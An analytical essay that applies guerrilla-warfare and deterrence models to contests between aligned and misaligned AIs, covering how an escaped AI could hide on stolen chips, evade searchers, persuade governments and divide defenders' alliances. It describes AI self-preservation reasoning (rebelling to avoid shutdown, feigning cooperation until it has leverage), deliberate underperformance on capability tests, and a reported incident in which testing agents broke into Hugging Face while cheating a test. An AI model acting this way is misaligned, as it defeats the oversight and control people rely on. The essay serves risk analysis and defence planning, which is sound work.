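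Defenders can slow this down by changing the system or planting false information. For example, they might leave a fake password that no honest employee would use and set an alarm to go off if someone tries it. A very capable attacker might suspect the trap, but then it would have to suspect real passwords too. These tricks could preserve some of the advantage, though probably less as the gap in skill grew.

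Tips from the public could also help find a hidden AI, as they helped the 101st Airborne Division in northern Iraq. An AI that worked through people would leave many traces that others might notice, such as an unexplained delivery of chips, a laboratory order that made no sense, or a colleague who had suddenly become frightened of his employer.

A more persuasive attacker could convince some witnesses that nothing was wrong and flood investigators with false reports. Investigators could check the reports by visiting the sites. Many false reports would waste their time, but persuasion would not change what they found in a warehouse full of chips. Tips would lose their value once the attacker no longer needed people or could control the places where people would otherwise see it at work.

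Buterin argues that in a short crisis, strong protection from manipulation may be needed only for politicians, civil servants and the company staff who make the important decisions. Protecting them is easier than protecting a whole population, but the attacker would also know whom to target.

### An attacker that searches ten times better

Deitchman's model gives a rough idea of how quickly concealment loses its value as an attacker gets better at searching. Rearranging his winning condition gives the number of regular soldiers, *y*₀, that a hidden force of *x*₀ guerrillas can match:

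*y*₀ = √(2 · *b* · *x*₀ ÷ *a*)

As before, *b* measures how deadly each guerrilla is, and *a* measures how well the regulars' blind fire works. In the earlier invented example, 50 guerrillas matched 1,000 regulars. If the regulars search ten times better, *a* becomes ten times as large, so *y*₀ falls by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. The 50 guerrillas then match only 316 regulars.

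Kaplan and colleagues derived a formula for a more general version of the model, and it gives the same factor of 3.2. In their version, the chance that a shot finds an insurgent is a separate function, which can represent anything from blind fire to perfect information. Multiplying that chance by ten throughout the battle divides the number of soldiers needed by 3.2.

The hidden guerrillas in the example do so well because they shoot at the people searching for them. Even after a tenfold improvement in searching, each is worth about six regulars. This looks fairly encouraging for a lagging AI that can also attack its searchers, but a backup on a hard drive doesn't attack anyone. Its *b* is zero, so it can't win a battle of this kind and can only avoid being found.

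If an attacker's search found half the remaining backups each month, defenders who started with 1,000 would have about one left after ten months. The table compares this with Deitchman's result.

| Attacker's search ability | Regulars that 50 hidden guerrillas can match | Time until about one of 1,000 backups remains |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 10 months |
| 10 times better | 316 | 1 month |
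| 100 times better | 100 | 3 days |

Making more backups helps little. At the original search rate, a million backups would last about 20 months, only twice as long as a thousand. The defenders would do better to make new copies faster than the attacker found them, or to store some where the search couldn't reach. To find an unplugged drive in a cellar, for example, the attacker would need informers, robots or a record of who bought it, because a tenfold improvement in hacking wouldn't help.

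A more intelligent AI might therefore be ten times better at one kind of search and hardly any better at another. The calculation also assumes the AI finds copies one at a time. If it found a list of every backup, it could destroy most of them at once, much as Israel exposed thousands of Hezbollah members through their pagers.

Whether the defenders should spread out their copies also depends on how well the attacker can see. Kaplan and colleagues found that insurgents should generally spread out if the government has trouble locating fighters inside their strongholds, because it then needs more soldiers to win everywhere. If the government can see every fighter, the insurgents do better to gather in one place. *Lanchester combat models*, in a passage on tank battles, warns that an enemy who learns to aim may divide a dispersed force, which then has to regroup quickly. Copies of an AI would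 have to communicate to regroup, and their messages might give them away.

Kaplan and colleagues assume that the government knows how many insurgents are in each village but not exactly where they are. An attacking AI might know as much about large data centres. If it was willing to destroy a whole building or cut off its power, it wouldn't need to know which machine was running the aligned AI, so concealment inside the data centre would give no protection.

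### When the misaligned AI is the one in hiding

A misaligned AI that had just escaped from its developer with only a few thousand stolen chips would be the weaker side in numbers. Most of the conditions that helped guerrillas would suit it better than they would suit an aligned AI.

A lagging AI could hide among the many ordinary computers whose owners rarely check what is running on them. It could also move to a country that refused to cooperate with the country searching for it. It would have no families or towns to defend. It wouldn't need popular support in the usual sense, because people could work for it online without knowing that their employer was an AI.

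Its opponents would also have to show restraint. They couldn't shut down every hospital network to remove one hidden program, which would protect the AI much as mixing with civilians protects Kaplan and colleagues' insurgents. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that defensive AIs would have to obey the law. An AI working for a private security company might have few legal options outside its clients' servers. An AI working for the police could act only within its own country and only after the attacker had broken a law, while the attacker could use any computer it broke into.

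Security teams might also have the wrong doctrine. If they designed their alarms to catch human criminals, they could miss an intruder that worked much faster or had no interest in money. They would probably adapt eventually, though perhaps as slowly as many armies did.

Even good detection might not be enough. INFORMS's *Mathematical Model Shows Why Defeating Insurgent Groups Like Taliban is So Difficult* (2009) summarises a study by Kress and Szechtman, which found that a government with good intelligence may only manage to contain an insurgency. A government can live for years with a few hundred guerrillas in the mountains, but it would be much less safe if it had contained an escaped AI that was still improving itself.

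The escaped AI would also be vulnerable, and it would be easiest to destroy while it had few copies. It would face the same trade-off as an aligned AI in hiding, because a powerful system needs a lot of computing power, and stolen computing power is harder to conceal in large amounts. It might have to run slowly, risk discovery by stealing more machines, or earn money to rent them.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates why detection and control of computers matter. Agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the company didn't connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. The agents ran on computing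 power that OpenAI controlled, so it could stop the tests and quarantine the main model's weights. Activity had already fallen sharply by then, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. These agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to survive, so the incident is weak evidence of how well an AI could hide if it wanted to.

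### When the roles would switch

The misaligned AI has to hide while it runs only on computers that other people could turn off. Once it gains machines whose owners can't or won't turn them off, perhaps through a front company or a friendly government, finding it no longer guarantees stopping it. People still have some control, because those machines need electricity, repairs and eventually replacement chips.

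Once a hiding AI could supply and defend the machines it depends on without willing human help, it could fight openly, as Mao expected his forces to do in the last stage of his war. The people and AIs opposing it might then have to hide.

Nobody knows how long this would take. The AI might need years to build its own chip factories and power stations. But if it persuaded a government to put it in charge of an army, the balance might change in days, because the soldiers and weapons would already exist. A large lead in persuasion could therefore be more dangerous than an equally large lead in engineering.

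The AI might also gain power without escaping or hiding its location. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes an AI that becomes deeply integrated into the economy, and perhaps into government and the armed forces, while concealing its real goals. People might be pleased with its work, and they would know exactly where it was running, so searching for stray copies would be useless. If it had broken no law, the police would have no grounds to act, and it might already be the stronger side by the time it attacked.

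The possibility of a switch matters when choosing defences, because a place where an aligned AI could hide may work just as well for a misaligned one. If governments allowed data centres that nobody could inspect, trusted AIs could shelter there after losing control of everything else, but an escaped AI could use them earlier, when it most needed somewhere to grow. Unplugged backups and manual controls are safer because they give a hidden attacker very little to exploit.

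Inspecting every large data centre would help people find an escaped AI while it was still weak. But if the AI later captured the inspectors' records, it would know where to find nearly all the computing power its opponents had left.

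## Whether staying power and outside help would protect a lagging AI

A lagging AI can gain some time by hiding, but that only helps if something useful happens in the meantime. The guerrillas in Algeria and Vietnam held out until the stronger side tired of the war, and Ukraine held out until foreign weapons arrived. A misaligned AI may never tire of fighting, and a very persuasive one could turn its opponents' allies against them.

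### Would a misaligned AI lose heart?

In Mack's theory, a great power gives up a small war because losing would not threaten its survival. France, for example, survived the loss of Algeria. But if a misaligned AI tried to seize control and failed, it could expect people to shut it down or retrain it to pursue different goals. Either would stop it from achieving its current goals, so it might have as much at stake as its opponents.

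Mack didn't think his theory covered enemies like this. He called wars against settler regimes, such as the one in Rhodesia, "fundamentally different from asymmetric conflicts", because the settlers only had to decide how to fight the insurgents, not whether to fight them.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much a misaligned AI might gain by rebelling. Suppose an AI receives one unit of reward for each time step it keeps running, and values a reward one step later at 99 percent of the same reward now. If people have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down at each step, staying obedient is worth about 50 units to it. If it seizes control, nobody can shut it down, which is worth 99 units minus whatever it loses in the fight. It therefore gains by fighting unless it would lose more than about 49 units. Even a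 small risk of shutdown then looks like a strong reason to rebel, but the model assumes that a takeover always succeeds.

An AI with safe copies elsewhere would have less to lose. It could fail in one place and carry on, as France did, but it could also attack again whenever it chose.

A misaligned AI has no voters, taxpayers or conscripts to get tired of a war. Mack expected long wars to divide even dictatorships, but copies of an AI with the same goals would have much less to disagree about. AIs with different goals might still become divided.

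War-weariness could still matter while the AI has to act through people. If it were secretly steering a government's war, it might not care how many soldiers died, but the ministers and voters would. Suppliers could also put pressure on it. Mack says that the Dutch settled with Indonesia's nationalists largely because the United States threatened to cut off their Marshall Plan aid. An AI that rents computers and buys electricity could face similar threats, at least until it had its own computers and power supply.

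The AI would also have to decide that it could not get what it wanted by force before it gave up. Sullivan's findings imply that the defenders' resolve would matter little if the AI wanted only land, energy and chips, which it might be able to take without their cooperation. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) mentions the American horses and mules that were replaced by tractors and motor vehicles. Most of the population disappeared, and the animals could not have prevented this by resisting.

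An aligned AI wouldn't get tired either, but the people it was protecting might. Mack noted that people unite against an invader only if they see resistance as a realistic alternative to surrender. In Nazi-occupied Europe, most people didn't see it that way until Germany began to lose. Communists, for whom surrender meant death, often led the resistance. A misaligned AI could offer most people a comfortable life and hide what it planned to do later, so they wouldn't see the danger that ought to unite them.

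### Why it might stop anyway

A misaligned AI might have a goal that needs only a few data centres, in which case it would gain little by taking everything else. Mohseni cites an argument by Matthew Barnett that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. This is plausible if the AI believes it is safe. But an AI with a small goal might still want a great deal of power to make sure that nobody could ever interfere with it, including by insisting on being able to correct it.

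The AI might also care about people a little, but Mohseni shows why that may not be enough once it no longer needs them. Suppose that to leave people as well off as they were before AI, the AI gives up 1 unit of its own goal and people gain 1 unit of welfare. The AI will do this willingly if it puts at least half its weight on their welfare. If it becomes ten times better at turning resources into what it wants, it gives up 10 units by leaving people the same resources, so it has to put at least 91 percent of its weight on their welfare. If it becomes a hundred times better, it has to put at least 99 percent. The exact percentages depend on the units, but the required weight keeps rising if the AI always has a use for more resources. It need not rise if the AI's goal can be satisfied, or if technology reduces the resources needed to support people as quickly as the AI improves.

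An AI that dislikes risk might prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble. Suppose it can get 40 percent of what it wants by keeping the peace, or fight for a 50 percent chance of getting everything and otherwise get nothing. An AI that cares only about its average outcome will fight. If it values each extra gain less than the last, for instance in proportion to the square root of its share, peace is worth 0.63 to it and war only 0.5. However, this reason for peace holds only if the AI trusts the peace to last. If it thinks people will probably shut it down, keeping the peace is also a gamble.

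A misaligned AI might also have rivals to worry about. It could hesitate to attack people if winning would leave it too weak to resist another misaligned AI. One AI might even expose the other's plans in return for a reward. People would have some advantages in making such a deal, because they have courts and a habit of honouring contracts, while an AI planning to break the law would give its partners good reason to doubt its promises. But the AIs could also agree to divide the world between them, and if two very capable AIs accused each other, people might not be able to tell which was lying.

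A bargain between people and AI could be worth more than a fight if each had something the other wanted. Mohseni gives a condition for when an AI that doesn't care about people would accept an agreement that leaves them at least as well off as before:

share of resources people need < share of output the AI would lose without them + damage they could do in a conflict, as a share of its output

Suppose people need 10 percent of the world's resources. The AI could produce 95 percent as much without them, and they could destroy 3 percent of its output if talks failed. Their leverage is 5 + 3 = 8 percent, less than the 10 percent they need. If the AI's potential output grows tenfold and the amount they can destroy stays the same, that 3 percent shrinks to 0.3 percent. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that people's leverage fades as AI improves. If AI kept creating new kinds of work that only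 people could do, that leverage might not fade.

Even a good bargain could fail because nobody could enforce it. An AI that expects to be much stronger next year can't easily convince anyone that it will keep this year's terms. People may then prefer to stop its development while they can, even though both sides might have gained from continuing it under a deal that held. Mohseni therefore suggests setting up binding arrangements early, but these would have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced them.

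*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* is more hopeful. It models an AI that chooses between trading with people and stealing from them, and points to many cases in which people have cooperated without a government forcing them to. Those cases are encouraging while each side can still hurt the other or refuse to deal with it, but less so if one side no longer cares whether the other refuses.

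### Deterring an attack beforehand

North Vietnam made the United States give up a war it had already started. Deterrence aims to prevent an attack, and it may work better on an AI because the AI would only have to calculate that attacking isn't worthwhile, without losing its will to fight.

We can show this with Saklakov's model if we add a chance that the takeover fails. Suppose a failed attack means permanent shutdown and fighting does the AI no other harm. The AI then gains by attacking only if 99 times its chance of success is greater than the value of staying obedient.

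| Risk of shutdown at each step if obedient | Value of staying obedient | Chance of success that makes an attack worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 units | Over 92% |
| 1% | 50 units | Over 51% |
| 10% | 9 units | Over 9% |

An AI that feels safe will attack only if it is almost certain to win, while one that expects to be shut down soon will attack even if it will probably lose. People therefore deter an AI best by making attacks likely to fail and giving it little to fear if it behaves. It is hard to offer that safety to a system they don't trust, because the obvious precaution is to shut it down.

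Another problem is that the AI can wait. If it has a 30 percent chance of winning now and expects a 95 percent chance next year, the threat only postpones the attack. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI threatened with deletion will pretend to cooperate until it has enough leverage to stop.

Threats can also make testing less useful. In Mohseni's model, if people announce that they will halt any AI above a certain level of ability, every highly capable AI does badly on the tests on purpose, unless the tests are good at catching this. That includes aligned AIs that value being allowed to continue. People can then no longer tell from the tests which systems are highly capable, and an AI caught hiding its ability isn't necessarily misaligned.

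*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence between states instead. If one country tried to build a superintelligence by itself, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by spying and secretly tampering with the training, then attack the cooling or power systems, and finally fire missiles at the data centres. The threat is supposed to stop anyone from trying. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM relies on striking first. A country only has to disrupt the project before it is finished, not survive an attack and hit back.

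Whether countries would do this is uncertain. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, imagines the United States in the lead and China deciding whether to attack. China would have to expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which he thinks about 70 percent likely. It would then have to delay the American project by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States would have to back down instead of risking a world war (60 percent):

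0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = about 25 percent

China might not attack if it expected to catch up, for example by stealing the American model.

Hendrycks and Khoja also answer critics at RAND, who argued that a country loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it destroyed, so it might as well continue. They reply that the threat of destruction would still slow the project, because protecting it takes money and effort away from research. That seems right, though slowing a project achieves less than deterring it.

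The threat could weaken over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread across many sites will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. If AI projects also became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, countries could threaten each other only with missiles, and using them could start a nuclear war.

MAIM could still help by preventing a misaligned AI from being built. It would do much less against one that had already spread to thousands of machines, because there would be no single building to hit. A lagging AI also couldn't make the threat on its own. It would need a state willing to act, with weapons the enemy didn't already control.

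### Does delay help the defenders?

Guerrillas usually want a long war, but delay helps only the side that gains more from it, which in the Caucasus was Russia. A leading AI could use a year to improve itself, buy robots and learn how its opponents defend themselves.

Suppose the leader starts out able to do jobs twice as long as the follower can, and the length of job the follower can do doubles every four months. The table shows what happens if the leader improves at the same pace, twice as fast, or more slowly.

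| Month | Follower | Leader doubling every 4 months | Leader doubling every 2 months | Leader doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 5 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 128 | 8 |
| Leader ÷ follower after a year | | 2 | 16 | 1 |

If both AIs improve at the same pace, a leader that starts out twice as good will still be twice as good after a year, but the danger may have changed. If a new kind of attack becomes possible at level 16, the leader reaches it in month 12 and the follower in month 16, so the defenders have to survive four months of an attack they can't yet carry out themselves.

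If the leader doubles every two months, it is sixteen times as good after eight months. Holding out would then make the defenders' position steadily worse, and they would do better to act early, while the gap was small.

Buterin described this difference in a 2024 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that if every AI grows exponentially, their relative power stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. The claim about exponential growth is true only if all the AIs have the same doubling time, since both AIs in the two-month column grow exponentially and the gap still widens.

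Faster-than-exponential growth can widen the gap even when both AIs follow the same rule. Suppose an AI at level 1 takes four months to double, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The leader starts at level 2, so its next two doublings take two months and one month. By month 3 it has reached level 8, while the follower is still below 1.7. The leader has gone from 2 times the follower's level to almost 5 times. No real AI could follow this rule for long, because the leader would become infinitely capable in month 4. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would slow it down first.

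Buterin thought the worst case was a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplied someone's computing power by a hundred. The leader could immediately use it to find the other big improvements first. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a less abrupt route, in which a company makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does research a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if that sped up progress only tenfold, the company would fit ten years of development into one.

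Delay can also favour the follower. In the last column of the table, the leader doubles every six months and loses its whole advantage by the end of the year. That could happen if the misaligned AI escaped with a few thousand stolen chips while companies kept improving trusted systems on millions. Followers can also copy ideas that the leader had to discover. Delay also gives governments time to notice a threat, argue about it and pass laws, and a few months might be enough to protect hospitals or restrict chip sales.

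Whether a long contest favours an AI therefore depends mainly on who controls the computers. It would probably hurt an escaped AI with little computing power and help one that has secretly taken over the leading company's data centres.

### Allies, and how an enemy could divide them

Foreign help was one of the biggest advantages a guerrilla movement could have. A lagging AI might get similar help from governments, other AI companies and other aligned AIs.

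Governments can provide physical force. If a misaligned AI is running in a warehouse, soldiers can surround the building and cut the power, however clever the AI is. Governments can also control the supply of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests making AI chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their permission to run. This would be a good way to shut down an AI running on stolen chips, unless the AI took control of the authority and disabled the defenders' chips instead.

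Defenders also need legal permission to act. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a defensive AI working for an army could act abroad, but normally not against the country's own citizens. One working for a secret service could do more, though another country that caught it might retaliate. Defenders can act most easily when an owner realises that an AI is out of control and invites them in, but an owner who thinks the AI is harmless, or who wants it to take over, won't invite them.

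Other AI companies could lend computing power. This would let a lagging AI run more copies and search more software for flaws, but it wouldn't make each copy more capable. The companies would also have to take those chips away from paying customers, perhaps to help a competitor. They could help more easily by sharing warnings and fixes for security flaws.

Other aligned AIs could check each other's work and watch for misaligned ones. Mohseni finds that this can collapse if too many of the watchers are misaligned themselves. In the model, an AI that leaves resources for people grows more slowly than one that keeps everything, so misaligned AIs spread unless the watchers catch and punish enough of them. The tipping point is:

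1 − (share that aligned AIs leave for people ÷ expected punishment when all the watchers are aligned)

Suppose aligned AIs leave 10 percent for people, and a misaligned AI that gets caught loses everything. If aligned watchers catch half of the misaligned AIs, the expected punishment is 50 percent, and misaligned AIs die out as long as they make up less than 1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 80 percent of the AIs. If the watchers catch only one in eight, this tipping point falls to 20 percent. Using people or much simpler software as some of the watchers would help, because a misaligned AI couldn't spread among them in the same way.

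An alliance of AIs also offers less protection than its size suggests if its members were trained on similar data by similar methods. They might all fail to notice the same trick or have the same hidden fault.

A persuasive enemy would try to turn some of the allies against the rest, as Cortés did in Mexico and the British did in southern Africa. A misaligned AI could offer a government a military advantage over its neighbour and a company a way to ruin its competitors. It could tell each of them that the others had already agreed. Unlike a colonial governor, it could also talk to millions of people separately.

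The allies might betray each other even if no one deceives them. Suppose a misaligned AI needs chips and three countries make them. Each country knows that if it refuses to sell, the AI can buy from the other two, so refusing seems to lose it money and achieve nothing. The countries have leverage only if they refuse together. Mohseni shows that competing suppliers get no better terms than if they had no agreement with the AI at all, however badly it needs what they sell.

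A joint agreement made in advance would make it harder for the AI to pick off countries one at a time. It could require that no country sell chips to a new buyer until inspectors from the others had visited the site. But a small group of countries that controlled the supply of chips would also have great power over everyone else. Mohseni calculates an example in which such a group keeps its bargaining power long after the rest of the population has lost its own. People outside the group would depend on its goodwill, and the AI could try to win them over by promising to free them from the group's control.

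### Losses the defenders could recover from

The Algerian rebels' defeat in Algiers wasn't final, because enough Algerians were left to continue the war. An aligned AI could recover from some defeats even more easily than a guerrilla movement, but the people it protects could not.

| Loss | Could the defenders recover? |
|---|---|
| Every running copy of the aligned AI | Yes, from one clean backup, if they still have chips and electricity |
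| A few data centres | Usually, if the factories that make chips survive |
| Large parts of the power grid | Slowly, because some transformers take years to replace |
| The AI's alignment | Only if someone notices and has a backup from before the change |
| The people who know how to build and check AI | Perhaps over many years, if others can learn from what they wrote down |
| Human control of governments and armies | Perhaps not against an AI that never gives it back |
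| Human lives | No |

A guerrilla army that loses nine-tenths of its fighters needs years to train new ones. An AI can go from one copy to thousands as soon as it has enough computers, so losing nearly all its copies may not matter much. The danger is a change that spreads to every copy. If an enemy altered the AI's goals and nobody noticed for a year, the defenders might replace all their old backups with corrupted ones. They should keep some old backups permanently, though these wouldn't help if the AI had been misaligned from the beginning.

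People could also lose control without any attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes companies and armies handing over more and more decisions to AI because competitors who use it are faster. Eventually nobody remembers how to run things without it, and switching it off would destroy people's livelihoods. A country that kept some factories and power stations under human management could still recover, but it would have to pay more for years while the danger seemed remote.

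Whether people survive a defeat depends on what the enemy does after it wins. Vietnam could lose its independence for decades and still regain it because the French wanted to rule the Vietnamese, not replace them. A misaligned AI might leave people alive but powerless, and a later generation might then get another chance if the AI made a mistake. But the AI wouldn't age, and it could watch everyone indefinitely. If it killed everyone, a backup of the lagging AI might remain intact in a vault, but there would be no people left for it to protect.

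The misaligned AI might recover from defeats much more easily. If it had one hidden copy left, it could try again later even after losing every other machine, as guerrillas did after their defeats. Its opponents would have to keep searching long after they thought they had won.
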